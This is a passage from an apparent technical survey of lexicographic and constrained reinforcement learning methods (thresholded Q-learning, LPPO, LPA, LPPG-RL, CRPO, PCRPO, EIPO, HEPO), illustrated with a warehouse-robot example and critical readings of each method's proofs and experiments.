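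A third version, *informed targets*, updates the first table with the value of the action that the second reward will select from the accepted ones. In the warehouse example, the safety values then reflect how the robot will actually drive. Four fast hours use up the limit of 0.05, so the robot drives fast for the last four hours of the shift. In the first four, no speed can keep the total within the limit, so it drives as cautiously as possible. It averages 0.055 collisions, which is slightly over the limit but well below 0.10.

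In the maze, learning with informed targets can oscillate. Once the value of standing still passes the threshold, the agent may choose to stand still, which lowers that value until the filter rejects the action. The value then recovers and the cycle repeats. Tercan and Prabhu can stop the policy from oscillating by adding a buffer, but the quality of the result depends on the initial values in the table. They developed this version for two objectives only, and it does not solve the longer maze either.

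Their most dependable fix is to add the missing memory to the state, so the driver's state becomes the current city and the money left, $c$. At the destination, the agent receives the enjoyment of the trip if $c\ge0$, and a penalty of $\lambda c$ if it has overspent, where $\lambda>0$. Ordinary Q-learning then works, and its usual convergence proof applies. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this single reward ranks any two trips in the same order as the original thresholds.

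The proof compares individual trips, so it doesn't cover choices that involve risk. Suppose the driver has 2 dollars left. The plain road costs 1 dollar and is worth 2 points of enjoyment. The scenic road is worth 9 points and costs 2 dollars, but with probability 0.1 it costs 3. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1λ, which exceeds the plain road's 2 whenever λ is less than 61. A designer who wants to rule out even a small risk of overspending must therefore choose λ as carefully as a weight.

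The larger state also slows learning. Tercan and Prabhu warn that during exploration, every arrival brings a penalty until the agent has learned to stay within the budget, so it may learn to avoid arriving at all. With several thresholds, the designer must also find out how many a single policy can meet. For four thresholds, a binary search takes at most three training runs, while adding the thresholds one at a time can take four.

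### One network for many thresholds

All these repairs require the designer to know the threshold in advance. If not, the simplest approach is to train a separate agent for each candidate threshold, which Dornheim describes as practical only when there are few good policies and the designer roughly knows where the Pareto front lies. His method, *generalised thresholded lexicographic ordering* (gTLO), instead learns action values that generalise across thresholds, so experience gathered under one threshold also improves the policies for others. A warehouse owner could then compare the robot's behaviour at safety thresholds of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 after a single training run.

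Dornheim cites earlier work on weighted sums as evidence that this kind of sharing saves data. In one comparison, a method that learned for all weights together needed less data than separate training once there were more than five settings. With gTLO, the designer needs to know less before training, but someone still has to choose a threshold before using the robot.

Dornheim tested gTLO on controlling a metal-forming process and on an image-based version of *deep-sea treasure*, a standard game in which a submarine must balance a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. The submarine receives the treasure only at the end and is penalized for taking longer, which gives it a reason to finish, so this game cannot reveal the failure that Tercan and Prabhu found in their first maze.

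## Training a policy directly under a ranking

Thresholded action-value methods can fail because each value estimates only the return from the rest of a run. *Policy-gradient methods* avoid this problem because they adjust the policy's parameters to raise its return over whole runs. They also suit continuous actions, such as steering angles, which a filter can't check one by one.

The agent first collects runs under its current policy. The update then makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected in that state, and less likely if it led to a lower one. The difference between the actual and expected return is the action's *advantage*, and a component called the *critic* estimates the expected return. Two standard algorithms, A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), work this way. PPO also discourages large policy changes in a single update.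 With several rewards, the agent can train a critic and calculate a gradient for each one. It must then combine these gradients into one step that respects the ranking.

### Protecting higher objectives with multipliers

Skalse and colleagues turn the ranking into a series of constrained problems:

1. Train on the first objective until it stops improving, and record the level $k_1$ that it has reached.
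2. Maximise the second objective while keeping the first at $k_1-\varepsilon$ or higher, where the slack ε shrinks towards zero during training.
3. Record the level of the second objective, protect both levels, and move on to the third objective.

For a policy with parameters θ, the second step amounts to maximising

$$J_2(\theta)+\lambda\big(J_1(\theta)-k_1+\varepsilon\big),$$

where the multiplier λ acts as a weight on the first objective. The algorithm adjusts it as training goes on:

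$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(k_1-\varepsilon-J_1(\theta))\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the first objective is below its protected level and falls while it is above.

Suppose the warehouse robot may mix policies A and C, and the first stage of training has reached A's safety of 0.99. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot drifts towards C until the multiplier passes 178, the tipping weight between the two policies, and then moves back towards A. The algorithm finds a weight that the designer would have struggled to guess, but the search can be slow. If the robot has drifted all the way to C and the learning rate η is 1, each update adds at most 0.09, so the multiplier needs about 2,000 updates to reach 178. If the designer counts deliveries per eight-hour shift instead of per hour, the search takes about 16,000 updates. The designer therefore still has to choose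 a learning rate that suits the units.

Going through the objectives one at a time would give a correct result but may take a lot of training data. Skalse and colleagues therefore run all the stages together at different speeds. The critics learn fastest, followed by the policy's updates for the first objective, the multiplier that protects it, the policy's updates for the second objective, and so on. Each process can treat the slower ones as fixed and the faster ones as finished. With three objectives, every update is a weighted sum of the three gradients with the weights

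$$c_1=\beta_1+\lambda_1(\beta_2+\beta_3),\qquad c_2=\beta_2+\lambda_2\beta_3,\qquad c_3=\beta_3,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the learning rate for objective $i$. The policy-gradient method is therefore still a weighted sum, but one whose weights change during training. Applied to PPO and A2C, it gives the algorithms LPPO and LA2C. On a cart-balancing task, running the stages together or one after another made only a modest difference.

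Skalse and colleagues prove that the combined algorithm keeps the convergence guarantee of the single-reward algorithm inside it. Under their conditions, LA2C converges to a policy that is approximately the best in its neighbourhood, and LPPO to one that is approximately the best overall, with an error that goes to zero as the width of its networks goes to infinity. The proof assumes at one step that a weighted sum of well-behaved objectives is also well behaved. This is reasonable for returns with a common discount factor, because their weighted sum is the return of an ordinary single reward, but it is false for functions in general.

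The protected level $k_1$ is the level at which training stopped improving, which may be below the best attainable level. If the robot's safety stalls at 0.95 during training, the multiplier will protect 0.95, even if 0.99 was possible.

### Three safety tests

Skalse and colleagues tested LPPO, LA2C and LDQN (a neural-network version of their lexicographic Q-learning) in three simulated environments. They trained each algorithm to minimise a safety cost as its first priority and to maximise a reward as its second.

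| Environment | Reward | Cost | Cost limit for rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart | Higher when the pole is higher | Leaving a safe region | 10 |
| GridNav: cross a large grid, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step | Reaching the goal quickly | Entering unsafe squares | 5 |
| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | 10 for reaching the destination | 1 per collision | 1 |

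The baselines were three constrained methods. RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC keeps the cost below its limit with a probability of at least 0.95. These methods are not designed to reduce the cost further once they meet their limits, so the comparison is only approximate, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each algorithm ten times in each environment.

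In CartSafe, every method except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. Of the safer methods, LDQN earned the most reward but sometimes left the safe region, while LA2C and LPPO were good at staying inside it but earned the least. Some policies never leave the region and still earn a high reward, so the ranking did not force LA2C and LPPO to earn so little. They had learned the first objective well but the second poorly.

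In GridNav, LDQN mostly stayed near the start, so it was the safest method but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO usually reached the goal and earned the most reward, with safety similar to that of RCPO and VaR_AC. If the random moves make every route to the goal slightly risky, a strict order with safety first requires the agent to stay put, like the parked robot, policy D. In that case LDQN followed the order more faithfully than LA2C and LPPO, even though most designers would prefer those two. The slack, set at 5% of the best action value, may also have helped keep LDQN near the start, because the slack nearly vanishes wherever the agent can avoid almost all cost.

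In Intersection, no method reduced collisions much below the level of an agent that acts at random. All of them still increased their reward, and LA2C and RCPO earned the most among the methods with a safety objective. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the ranked algorithms go on to optimise the second objective when the first is too difficult. For a safety engineer, this failure would be dangerous because the car gets better at reaching its destination while colliding about as often as before. The ranking also sets no minimum level of safety that would stop training.

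These algorithms guarantee safety only in the policy they eventually learn, not during training, so a designer who uses them on a real robot would need a simulator or other protection during the early stages.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

A multiplier takes time to respond to a conflict between objectives. *Gradient projection* instead changes the direction of each update before the policy moves. Let $a$ be the gradient of the higher objective and $g$ the gradient of the lower one. If $a^Tg\ge0$, a small step along $g$ doesn't reduce the higher objective, so the algorithm leaves $g$ alone. Otherwise it removes the part that points against $a$:

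$$d=g-\frac{a^Tg}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

If the higher objective has gradient (1, 0) and the lower one has gradient (−1, 1), moving left and up would improve the lower objective, but moving left would hurt the higher one. The projection removes the leftward part, so the step is (0, 1), straight up. If the lower gradient is (−1, 0) instead, the projected step is (0, 0), because the lower objective can improve only at the expense of the higher one.

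The scale of the higher reward doesn't affect $d$. Doubling that reward only doubles $a$, so the algorithm doesn't have to find an exchange rate between the two rewards. For a robot that can only change its mix of A and C, the gradients of safety and deliveries always point in opposite directions. Projection therefore blocks every step towards C, and training on safety moves the robot to A, as a strict order requires.

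Uchibe and Doya used this kind of projection in *Finding Intrinsic Rewards by Embodied Evolution and Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2008). When no direction satisfied all the constraints, their method dropped the most violated ones first. Tercan and Prabhu object that this ignores the ranking, since the most violated constraint could also be the most important.

They also point out that a perpendicular step can still lower the higher objective, because the step has some length. Suppose the higher objective is $x-y^2/2$ and the lower one is $y-x$. At the origin, their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), as in the earlier example. With a learning rate of 0.1, the projected step leads to (0, 0.1), where the higher objective has fallen from 0 to −0.005. This loss is small, but such losses can add up over the many thousands of steps that training may take.

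Tercan and Prabhu therefore project onto a *hypercone*, the set of directions that make an angle of at most 90° − Δ with the higher gradient. In the example, Δ = 10° turns the step from (0, 1) into about (0.14, 0.80), which leans slightly towards the higher gradient. At the same learning rate, the higher objective now rises by about 0.011, and the lower one rises by 0.066 instead of 0.1. A larger Δ protects the higher objective more but slows progress on the lower one. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary projection.

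### Projection with thresholds

Tercan and Prabhu built hypercones into their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA). It calculates each update in three steps:

1. Find the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, or take the last objective if all the thresholds are met.
2. Project its gradient onto the hypercone of each higher-ranked objective in turn.
3. Use the result if it lies inside all the hypercones; otherwise, stop.

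An optional rule ignores any higher-ranked objective that exceeds its threshold by a chosen buffer. The warehouse robot could then trade safety above 0.95 for more deliveries.

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, for concave and smooth objectives, sufficiently small steps improve the current objective without lowering higher-ranked ones. The return of a neural network policy is generally not concave in its parameters, so the proof does not cover the networks in their experiments.

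The third step can also stop training too early. Suppose Δ = 0, the two higher gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the lower gradient is (−1, −1, 1). Projecting against each higher gradient once gives (−0.5, −0.5, 1), which would reduce the first objective, so the algorithm stops. But a step along (0, 0, 1) would improve the lower objective and, to a first approximation, leave both higher objectives unchanged.

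Tercan and Prabhu combined LPA with REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, and chose two maze tasks that thresholded Q-learning can't handle. They counted a run as successful if its final policy succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes. Seven of 10 runs were successful when avoiding bad tiles ranked first and speed second, and four of 10 were when reaching the goal ranked first and avoiding bad tiles second. The method can therefore solve both tasks, but a designer would have to train several times and check each policy.

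In a task that required finding a fruit with the right mix of six nutrients, ordinary projection failed, but LPA succeeded with a suitable Δ. The result was sensitive to Δ and is an average of only three runs. The designer must therefore choose this angle, which has no obvious meaning in the warehouse, as well as the order of the objectives and a threshold for each one except the last.

Thresholds on random outcomes need further care because the REINFORCE version compares each threshold with the total reward from a single run. In the warehouse, a shift scores 1 if there is no collision and 0 if there is one, so thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95 would have the same effect. To distinguish them, the designer would have to average over many shifts. For policy B, with a safety of 0.97, it takes about 290 shifts before the average is two standard errors above a threshold of 0.95.

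Rare collisions also make the safety gradient hard to estimate. Under policy A, about four out of five batches of 20 shifts contain no collision and so provide no information about which actions cause one. No form of projection can protect safety if the estimated safety gradient is mostly noise. Tercan and Prabhu acknowledge that their algorithm may be sensitive to this noise and suggest using a critic to reduce it.

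### Projection without thresholds

*LPPG-RL* (the name stands for Lexicographically Projected Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning) drops both the thresholds and the cone angle. For the top $N$ objectives, with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_N$, it looks for the direction $d$ that solves

$$\min_d\ \|d-g_N\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g_i^Td\ge0\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N.$$

This is the direction closest to the gradient of objective $N$ that doesn't reduce any of the objectives above it, to a first approximation.

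Projecting against each gradient once may not find this direction. Suppose the higher gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the lower one is (−1, −2). The first projection gives (0, −2) and the second gives (1, −1), which is allowed but isn't the closest allowed direction. *Dykstra's projection algorithm*, from 1986, cycles through the gradients repeatedly. It stores the change each projection makes and undoes it before projecting against the same gradient again. Its second round gives (0.5, −0.5), which is the closest allowed direction.

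In tests with three objectives, Dykstra's algorithm took about 0.9 milliseconds per direction, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest of three general-purpose solvers. With 50 objectives, this advantage almost disappeared. All the solvers found practically the same direction, so the choice affects only the speed of training.

Projection alone can stall. The chosen direction may be perpendicular to the gradient of a higher-ranked objective, which then stops improving before it reaches its best value, or the gradients may conflict so badly that only a zero step is allowed. LPPG-RL therefore draws a rank $N$ at random before each update, with every rank equally likely, and ignores the objectives ranked below $N$. If the resulting step is zero, it tries $N-1$. With four objectives, about a quarter of the draws select the first objective alone. The lowest objective takes part in only about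 a quarter of the updates and may get worse during the others.

*LPPG-RL* includes a proof of convergence to a policy that is at least locally the best under the ranking. But the proof limits the learning rate to at most

$$\min_i\ \frac{2\,g_i^Td}{L_i\,\|d\|^2},$$

where $L_i$ describes how quickly the gradient of objective $i$ can change. When the projection has to remove a conflict, $d$ is perpendicular to at least one higher gradient. The numerator is then zero, and so is the largest learning rate that the proof allows. For the step (0, 1) and the higher gradient (1, 0), for example, no positive learning rate qualifies. This is the problem of finite steps that Tercan and Prabhu address with hypercones. The guarantee therefore does not cover conflicts between objectives, which are the main reason to use the method.

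### The navigation experiments

The main experiments in *LPPG-RL* use a point that moves around a 10 × 10 map with a rectangular obstacle in the middle. The first objective is to stay on the map, and its best possible score is 100. The second is to avoid the obstacle, and its best possible score is 0. One or two goals rank below these. Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds.

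The results for two goals are below. The figures are average returns, with standard deviations for the goals.

| Order and method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Higher-ranked goal | Lower-ranked goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green first: LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 ± 66 | 246 ± 604 |
| Green first: LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 ± 62 | 382 ± 612 |
| Green first: LPPG-RL without random $N$ | 98 | 0 | 199 ± 391 | 604 ± 13 |
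| Green first: LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 ± 93 | 459 ± 71 |
| Red first: LPA | 97 | 0 | 603 ± 48 | −39 ± 11 |
| Red first: LPPO | 100 | −10 | 785 ± 30 | 197 ± 231 |
| Red first: LPPG-RL without random $N$ | 98 | 0 | 258 ± 375 | 612 ± 22 |
| Red first: LPPG-RL | 97 | 0 | 591 ± 42 | 426 ± 38 |

Reversing the ranking is a useful test because the two goals are symmetric and have the same kind of reward. When the green goal ranks higher, the agent mostly passes the obstacle on the left and earns more from green. When red ranks higher, it mostly passes on the right and earns more from red, so the ranking must have caused the change. Any designer with two comparable objectives could run the same test.

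*LPPG-RL* ranks its own method best because it is the only one that completes all the objectives. A strict comparison of the averages would instead put LPPO first in both orders, because it scores 100 on the first objective, staying on the map, even though it fails to avoid the obstacle. LPPG-RL would come last, although it is only three or four points behind LPPO on that first objective. A designer has to disregard this gap for LPPG-RL's better obstacle avoidance to count.

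The same thing happens on the map with one goal. LPA scored 100 for staying on the map but −19 for avoiding the obstacle, while LPPG-RL scored 98 and 0. A strict order would rank LPA higher, even though it cuts through the obstacle, because it scored two points more on the first objective. *LPPG-RL* attributes the missing two points to leftover exploration and still counts the objective as complete. This is sensible, but it allows a slack of at least two points.

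*LPPG-RL* attributes the other methods' failures to tuning. LPA usually stopped optimizing the lower objectives because suitable thresholds are hard to find without prior knowledge, and LPPO was sensitive to its multiplier settings. On the map with one goal, both met the obstacle objective early and moved on to the goal, then got stuck on routes that clipped the obstacle. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when LPA and LPPO are poorly tuned, but it is weaker evidence of how well they could do with good settings.

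Without the random choice of $N$, LPPG-RL did better on the lower-ranked goal than on the higher-ranked one. According to *LPPG-RL*, early runs cover only a small part of the map, so the gradient estimates are biased and some harmful directions look safe. The agent then spends more time near the lower-ranked goal, which increases the bias. Training regularly on the higher objectives alone brings the agent back to the neglected parts of the map.

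A separate test used a simulated humanoid with 17 joint controls. Staying upright ranked first, moving forward second and saving energy third. Over five seeds, LPPG-RL scored 543 for staying upright, compared with 571 for ordinary PPO with the default weights, a difference within the noise. LPPG-RL scored higher for moving forward, at 108 against 62, and had a lower energy penalty, at 16 against 27. Each step upright earned 5 points, so both humanoids fell after roughly 110 steps, while an episode in this simulator normally lasts up to 1,000. The test shows that projection can run on a larger problem, but neither method came close to keeping the humanoid upright for a full episode.

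### What the designer still has to know

*LPPG-RL* claims to need no extra settings or prior knowledge, and all its experiments used the same slack of zero. But the designer's ranking must stay fixed during training, which *LPPG-RL* lists as a limitation. The current method therefore doesn't suit a robot that should rank recharging above deliveries only when its battery is low.

LPPG-RL can do without thresholds partly because it aims at a strict order. If the warehouse owner would accept a safety of 0.95 in return for more deliveries, someone has to supply that number. LPPG-RL allows a slack $\varepsilon_i$, but it works differently from the 0.03 in the robot example. It replaces the condition $g_i^Td\ge0$ with $g_i^Td\ge-\varepsilon_i$, which limits how quickly an objective may fall in each update, but these falls can add up for as long as training continues. Setting the slack to 0.03 therefore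 doesn't guarantee a safety within 0.03 of the best.

The designers of the navigation rewards also used what they knew about ranking. Once the agent has reached a goal, it keeps receiving that goal's reward wherever it goes. *LPPG-RL* explains that this makes the agent move on to the next goal instead of staying still. Without it, every step spent away from the first goal would lower a higher-ranked return, and the second goal might never affect what the agent does. The second goal can guide the agent only if staying and leaving earn the same return on the first, so the designers built that tie into the reward.

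### Restricting the actions at each priority

Another method, from *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023), handles continuous actions by restricting the available actions instead of the gradient. The agent learns the objectives one at a time, starting with the top one, which it learns without restrictions. It then learns each lower objective in a version of the environment that contains only the actions whose value under every higher objective is close enough to the best.

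The training uses *soft Q-learning*, whose policy favors actions with higher values but doesn't always choose the best one. The algorithm can learn from data that another policy collected. Lower objectives never affect the learning of higher ones, so the designer can reuse earlier solutions. For example, a warehouse team that changes its delivery reward could keep the safety values and retrain only the delivery objective and those below it.

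The designer must still choose a slack, which is how far an action's value may fall below the best and still be acceptable. *LPPG-RL* argues that the method relies on a computationally intensive grid search over continuous actions and can fail when the action values of different objectives have different scales. Suppose the robot chooses a fraction $x$ of its full speed, and the safety value is $1-0.1x^2$. A slack of 0.001 allows speeds up to 10% of the maximum. If an engineer multiplies the safety reward by ten, the same slack allows only about 3%, although the risk at each speed hasn't changed.

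*Lexicographic Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines slack by action probabilities instead of action values, according to Tercan and Prabhu. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but a slack on them would be hard to translate into collisions per shift.

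## Switching between rewards during training

In its simplest form, a switching rule picks one reward at a time, and the agent takes an ordinary gradient step on that reward alone. Multipliers and projections instead combine the gradients of several rewards into one step. With switching, the designer doesn't need to specify how much of one reward is worth giving up for another, but must decide what triggers the switch.

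### Switching on a broken limit

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, introduced a method that trains on the reward until some cost exceeds its limit. The name is short for constraint-rectified policy optimization. Each cost $J_i$ has a limit $d_i$, and all the costs share a tolerance η. An update goes as follows:

1. The algorithm estimates the current policy's action values for the reward and for every cost, and uses them to estimate each expected cost.
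2. If every estimated cost is at most $d_i+\eta$, it adds the current policy to a list of acceptable policies and takes one step to raise the reward.
3. Otherwise, it picks any cost above $d_i+\eta$ and takes one step to lower it.

At the end, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the list. With a single cost, a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 2, the switch comes at 27:

| Update | Measured cost | Step taken | On the list? |
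|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | Lower the cost | No |
| 2 | 28 | Lower the cost | No |
| 3 | 26 | Raise the reward | Yes |
| 4 | 24 | Raise the reward | Yes |
| 5 | 28 | Lower the cost | No |

The third policy goes on the list even though it breaks the limit of 25. A designer who can't accept a measured cost above 25 should therefore set the limit to 23.

The switch is immediate, whereas a multiplier that has grown large while the agent was breaking a limit takes time to shrink. Until it does, it keeps pushing the cost down further than necessary. Xu and colleagues see this delay as the main disadvantage of multipliers.

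They also prove that the rule converges. For a policy stored as a table over $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, two quantities shrink together over $T$ updates: the shortfall in reward compared with the best policy that meets the limits, and the amount by which the returned policy exceeds each limit. With high probability, both are at most of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

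Halving this bound takes four times as many updates. Each update also needs more accurate action values, so the evaluation steps per update grow roughly in proportion to $T$, and the total work increases about sixteenfold. The proof covers a policy drawn at random from the list, not the last policy in training, which may have just broken a limit.

For policies that use a two-layer neural network of width $m$, the bound has an extra error term that shrinks only as $m^{-1/8}$. Halving that term would take a network 256 times as wide, so the guarantee is of little use for networks of ordinary size. The best earlier bound on constraint violations for a multiplier method shrank as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it took sixteen times as many updates, compared with four times as many for switching.

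Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks with two costs each. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost for entering certain areas or letting the pole lean too far. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-link arm and incurs a cost for applying torque while either link swings in a prohibited direction. With a tolerance of 0.5 and ten random seeds, CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. A multiplier method with a carefully tuned step size also met the limits eventually, but took much longer and tended to enforce them too strictly or too loosely along the way, which reduced its reward.

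The designer has to supply a limit for each cost and a tolerance. Xu and colleagues report that performance barely changed across a wide range of tolerances. If no policy can meet the limits, the list should stay empty and the algorithm has nothing to return. This makes unattainable limits much easier to notice than an unattainable threshold in a ranking.

CRPO doesn't rank the costs, since it may work on any broken limit. But the proof holds no matter how it chooses among them, so a designer could have the algorithm always pick the most important broken limit. The warehouse robot would then work on reducing injuries before reducing damage to goods.

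### Oscillation near the limit

Suppose the warehouse robot mixes policies A and C, and each update changes the share of shifts that use C by 0.1. With a safety limit of 0.95 and no tolerance, the best share is 4/9, or about 0.44. Training on deliveries raises the share from 0 to 0.5, where safety falls to 0.945. The next update lowers the share to 0.4, and it then alternates between 0.5 and 0.4. Only policies with a share of 0.4 or less go on the list, so the robot makes at most 10.4 deliveries an hour, compared with 11.1 at the best share. With updates of 0.01, the share alternates between 0.44 and 0.45 and the robot can make 11.04 deliveries an hour, but reaching that range takes ten times as many updates.

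Noise makes the switching more erratic. Suppose the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 20 and the algorithm averages over 100 runs, so the measured cost has a standard error of 2. Measurements of 26, 24 and 28 could come from three policies with the same true cost of 26. If the algorithm takes a cost step whenever the measured cost exceeds 27, a policy with a true cost of 26 would trigger a needless one about 31% of the time. A policy with a true cost of 28 would get onto the list just as often. Averaging over 1,600 runs would reduce both error rates to about 2%. A larger tolerance also prevents needless cost steps, but it lets policies with higher true costs onto the list.

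In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) argue that CRPO wastes samples near the limit because its reward and cost steps work against each other. Their method, PCRPO, puts a band around the limit. The agent trains only on the cost when the measured cost is above the band, only on the reward when it is below, and on both when it is inside. With a limit of 25 and a band from 23 to 27, the agent would train on cost, cost, both, both and cost, in that order, for the measured costs in the table.

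When the two gradients conflict inside the band, PCRPO projects each one against the other and averages the results. In the earlier projection example, the gradients were (1, 0) for lowering the cost and (−1, 1) for raising the reward. Projecting them gives (0.5, 0.5) for the cost and, as before, (0, 1) for the reward, so the averaged step is (0.25, 0.75). A small step in this direction lowers the cost and raises the reward.

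The projected gradients are zero when the original gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as they do for a robot that can only change its mix of A and C. Suppose the band covers safety levels from 0.94 to 0.96. If training starts from policy A and takes small steps, it stalls when safety reaches 0.96, at 9.3 deliveries an hour. If it starts from C, it stalls at 0.94 and the robot never meets the safety limit. The convergence result of Gu and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it requires the angle between the gradients to be less than 180°.

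Shrinking the band during training avoids the problem. In one test, Gu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot using a band that extended 20 units above and below the cost limit. The cost settled at the band's boundary when the band was fixed. When the band gradually shrank to nothing, the cost settled at the limit and the reward stayed high.

PCRPO earned more reward at a lower safety cost than CRPO on this walking task and on a humanoid standing-up task. On two further tasks with speed limits, PCRPO stayed within the limits, while two of the three methods compared with it did not. In the comparisons with CRPO, however, safety training began only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration. That delay may be harmless in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable on a real robot.

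Gu and colleagues also warn that the algorithm calculates the projection from the same noisy gradients that it then combines, which can bias the result. They recommend spending longer on estimating the action values. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) builds on PCRPO and uses the same three modes to reduce oscillation. CRPO's proof still holds, but these results suggest that switching abruptly is not the best way to use a limit.

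### Controlling an exploration bonus

An *exploration bonus* is an auxiliary reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It can help an agent find a task reward that random actions would almost never reach, but it can also distract the agent from an easy task. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents do far better with a bonus than without one, whereas in *James Bond* they do worse. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, wanted one method that would suit both games. Their goal is

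$$\max_\pi\ J_{\text{task}}(\pi)+J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{task}}(\pi').$$

Every policy that meets this constraint has the same task return, so only the bonus can be used to rank them. The goal is therefore a strict lexicographic order with the task first, and the bonus would only break ties in the final policy. In practice, the bonus helps earlier, while the agent is still searching for the best task return.

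Since nobody knows the best task return in advance, the method, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), compares the main policy with a reference policy trained on the task reward alone. The main policy trains on

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{bonus}},\qquad \alpha\ge0.$$

The weight α rises when the main policy earns less task reward than the reference policy and falls when it earns more. The bonus never disappears, but at α = 9 the task reward counts ten times as much as at α = 0.

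EIPO alternates between training its main policy and its reference policy. In one stage, the reference policy collects the runs and the main policy learns from them. In the other stage, they swap roles. A stage ends when the weighted difference between the two policies' returns stops moving in the intended direction. Chen and colleagues found that switching after every update hurt performance, probably because neither policy got enough training. Sharing runs also helps the reference policy, which can learn from rewards that the more exploratory main policy has found. This raises the standard that the main policy has to match as training continues.

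They tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game. The bonus was *random network distillation*, which pays the agent for states where a network still predicts badly. They measured how likely each method was to score higher than training on the task reward alone:

| Method | Probability of beating task reward alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 0.49 | 0.46–0.52 |
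| EIPO | 0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |

EIPO also beat a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. A single schedule can't suit every game, because the weight α rose over time in most games but fell towards the end of training in *Carnival*, just as the score jumped.

The evidence is weaker for the games where exploration matters most, which are those where a fixed bonus beats the task reward alone. EIPO's average normalised score on these games was 436, compared with 427 for an improved version of the fixed bonus. EIPO evidently did no harm here, but both confidence intervals run from around 100 to more than 850, so it is unclear whether it helped.

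The designer doesn't have to choose a weight for the bonus, but still has to set the starting value of α and its step size. The same settings worked across all 61 games with one kind of bonus. With another kind, the gains were less consistent, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the bonus or the settings was the cause.

### Controlling hand-written auxiliary rewards

Engineers also write auxiliary rewards by hand, for example to reward a robot arm for moving closer to a cabinet that it should open. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) found in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that EIPO works less well with such rewards. On 29 simulated robot tasks, it did better than training on the task reward alone, but no better than training on the auxiliary reward alone. Two of the three researchers had also worked on EIPO, so a careless implementation is unlikely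 to explain the result.

The problem is the reference policy. A robot that gets a reward only when the cabinet is open may never open it, so matching a policy trained on that reward is easy. The successor method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), therefore uses a reference policy $\pi_H$ trained only on the auxiliary reward:

$$\max_\pi\ J_{\text{task}}(\pi)+J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge J_{\text{task}}(\pi_H).$$

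HEPO adjusts α much as EIPO does but drops the alternating stages. Each policy collects half the runs, and both learn from all of them. In tests on a few of the tasks, collecting runs in alternation caused performance to drop midway through training and not fully recover.

On the 29 tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained only on the auxiliary rewards, which experts had heavily engineered. Training on a plain sum of the task and auxiliary rewards did slightly worse than training on the auxiliary rewards alone. Lee and colleagues then asked twelve graduate students with varying experience to write their own auxiliary rewards for the cabinet task in a short time. With the students' rewards, HEPO scored 0.94 and ordinary training scored 0.44, on a scale where ordinary training with the expert reward scores 1. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards. Some students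 had given a term an unsuitable weight, and two had used the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

HEPO's constraint gives little protection against an auxiliary reward as bad as that. Suppose opening the cabinet is worth 1 and staying away from it is worth 10. The reference policy never opens the cabinet, so its task return is zero and every other policy meets the constraint. The best policy under HEPO's objective then stays away too. EIPO's constraint would rule this policy out if the task-only policy had learned to open the cabinet. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which reward would produce the better robot on its own. If the task reward is sparse and the auxiliary reward is sensible, that is probably the auxiliary reward, which favours HEPO.

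HEPO has no proof that it converges to the best policy, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Training two policies also takes a lot of memory if the models are large.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that learns how to combine the rewards instead. An inner loop trains a policy on a blend of the primary and auxiliary rewards, while an outer loop adjusts the blend so that the policy does well on the primary reward. The outer loop can reduce the weight of a harmful auxiliary reward to zero, which would deal with the reversed sign, at least in principle.

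### Switching by trajectory

A switch can also depend on what happened in a single run. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, wanted to find several different ways of winning a game. Their method, RSPO, trains one policy at a time and requires each new policy to differ from all the earlier ones. It measures the novelty of a trajectory τ by how unlikely its actions would have been under an earlier policy $\pi_j$:

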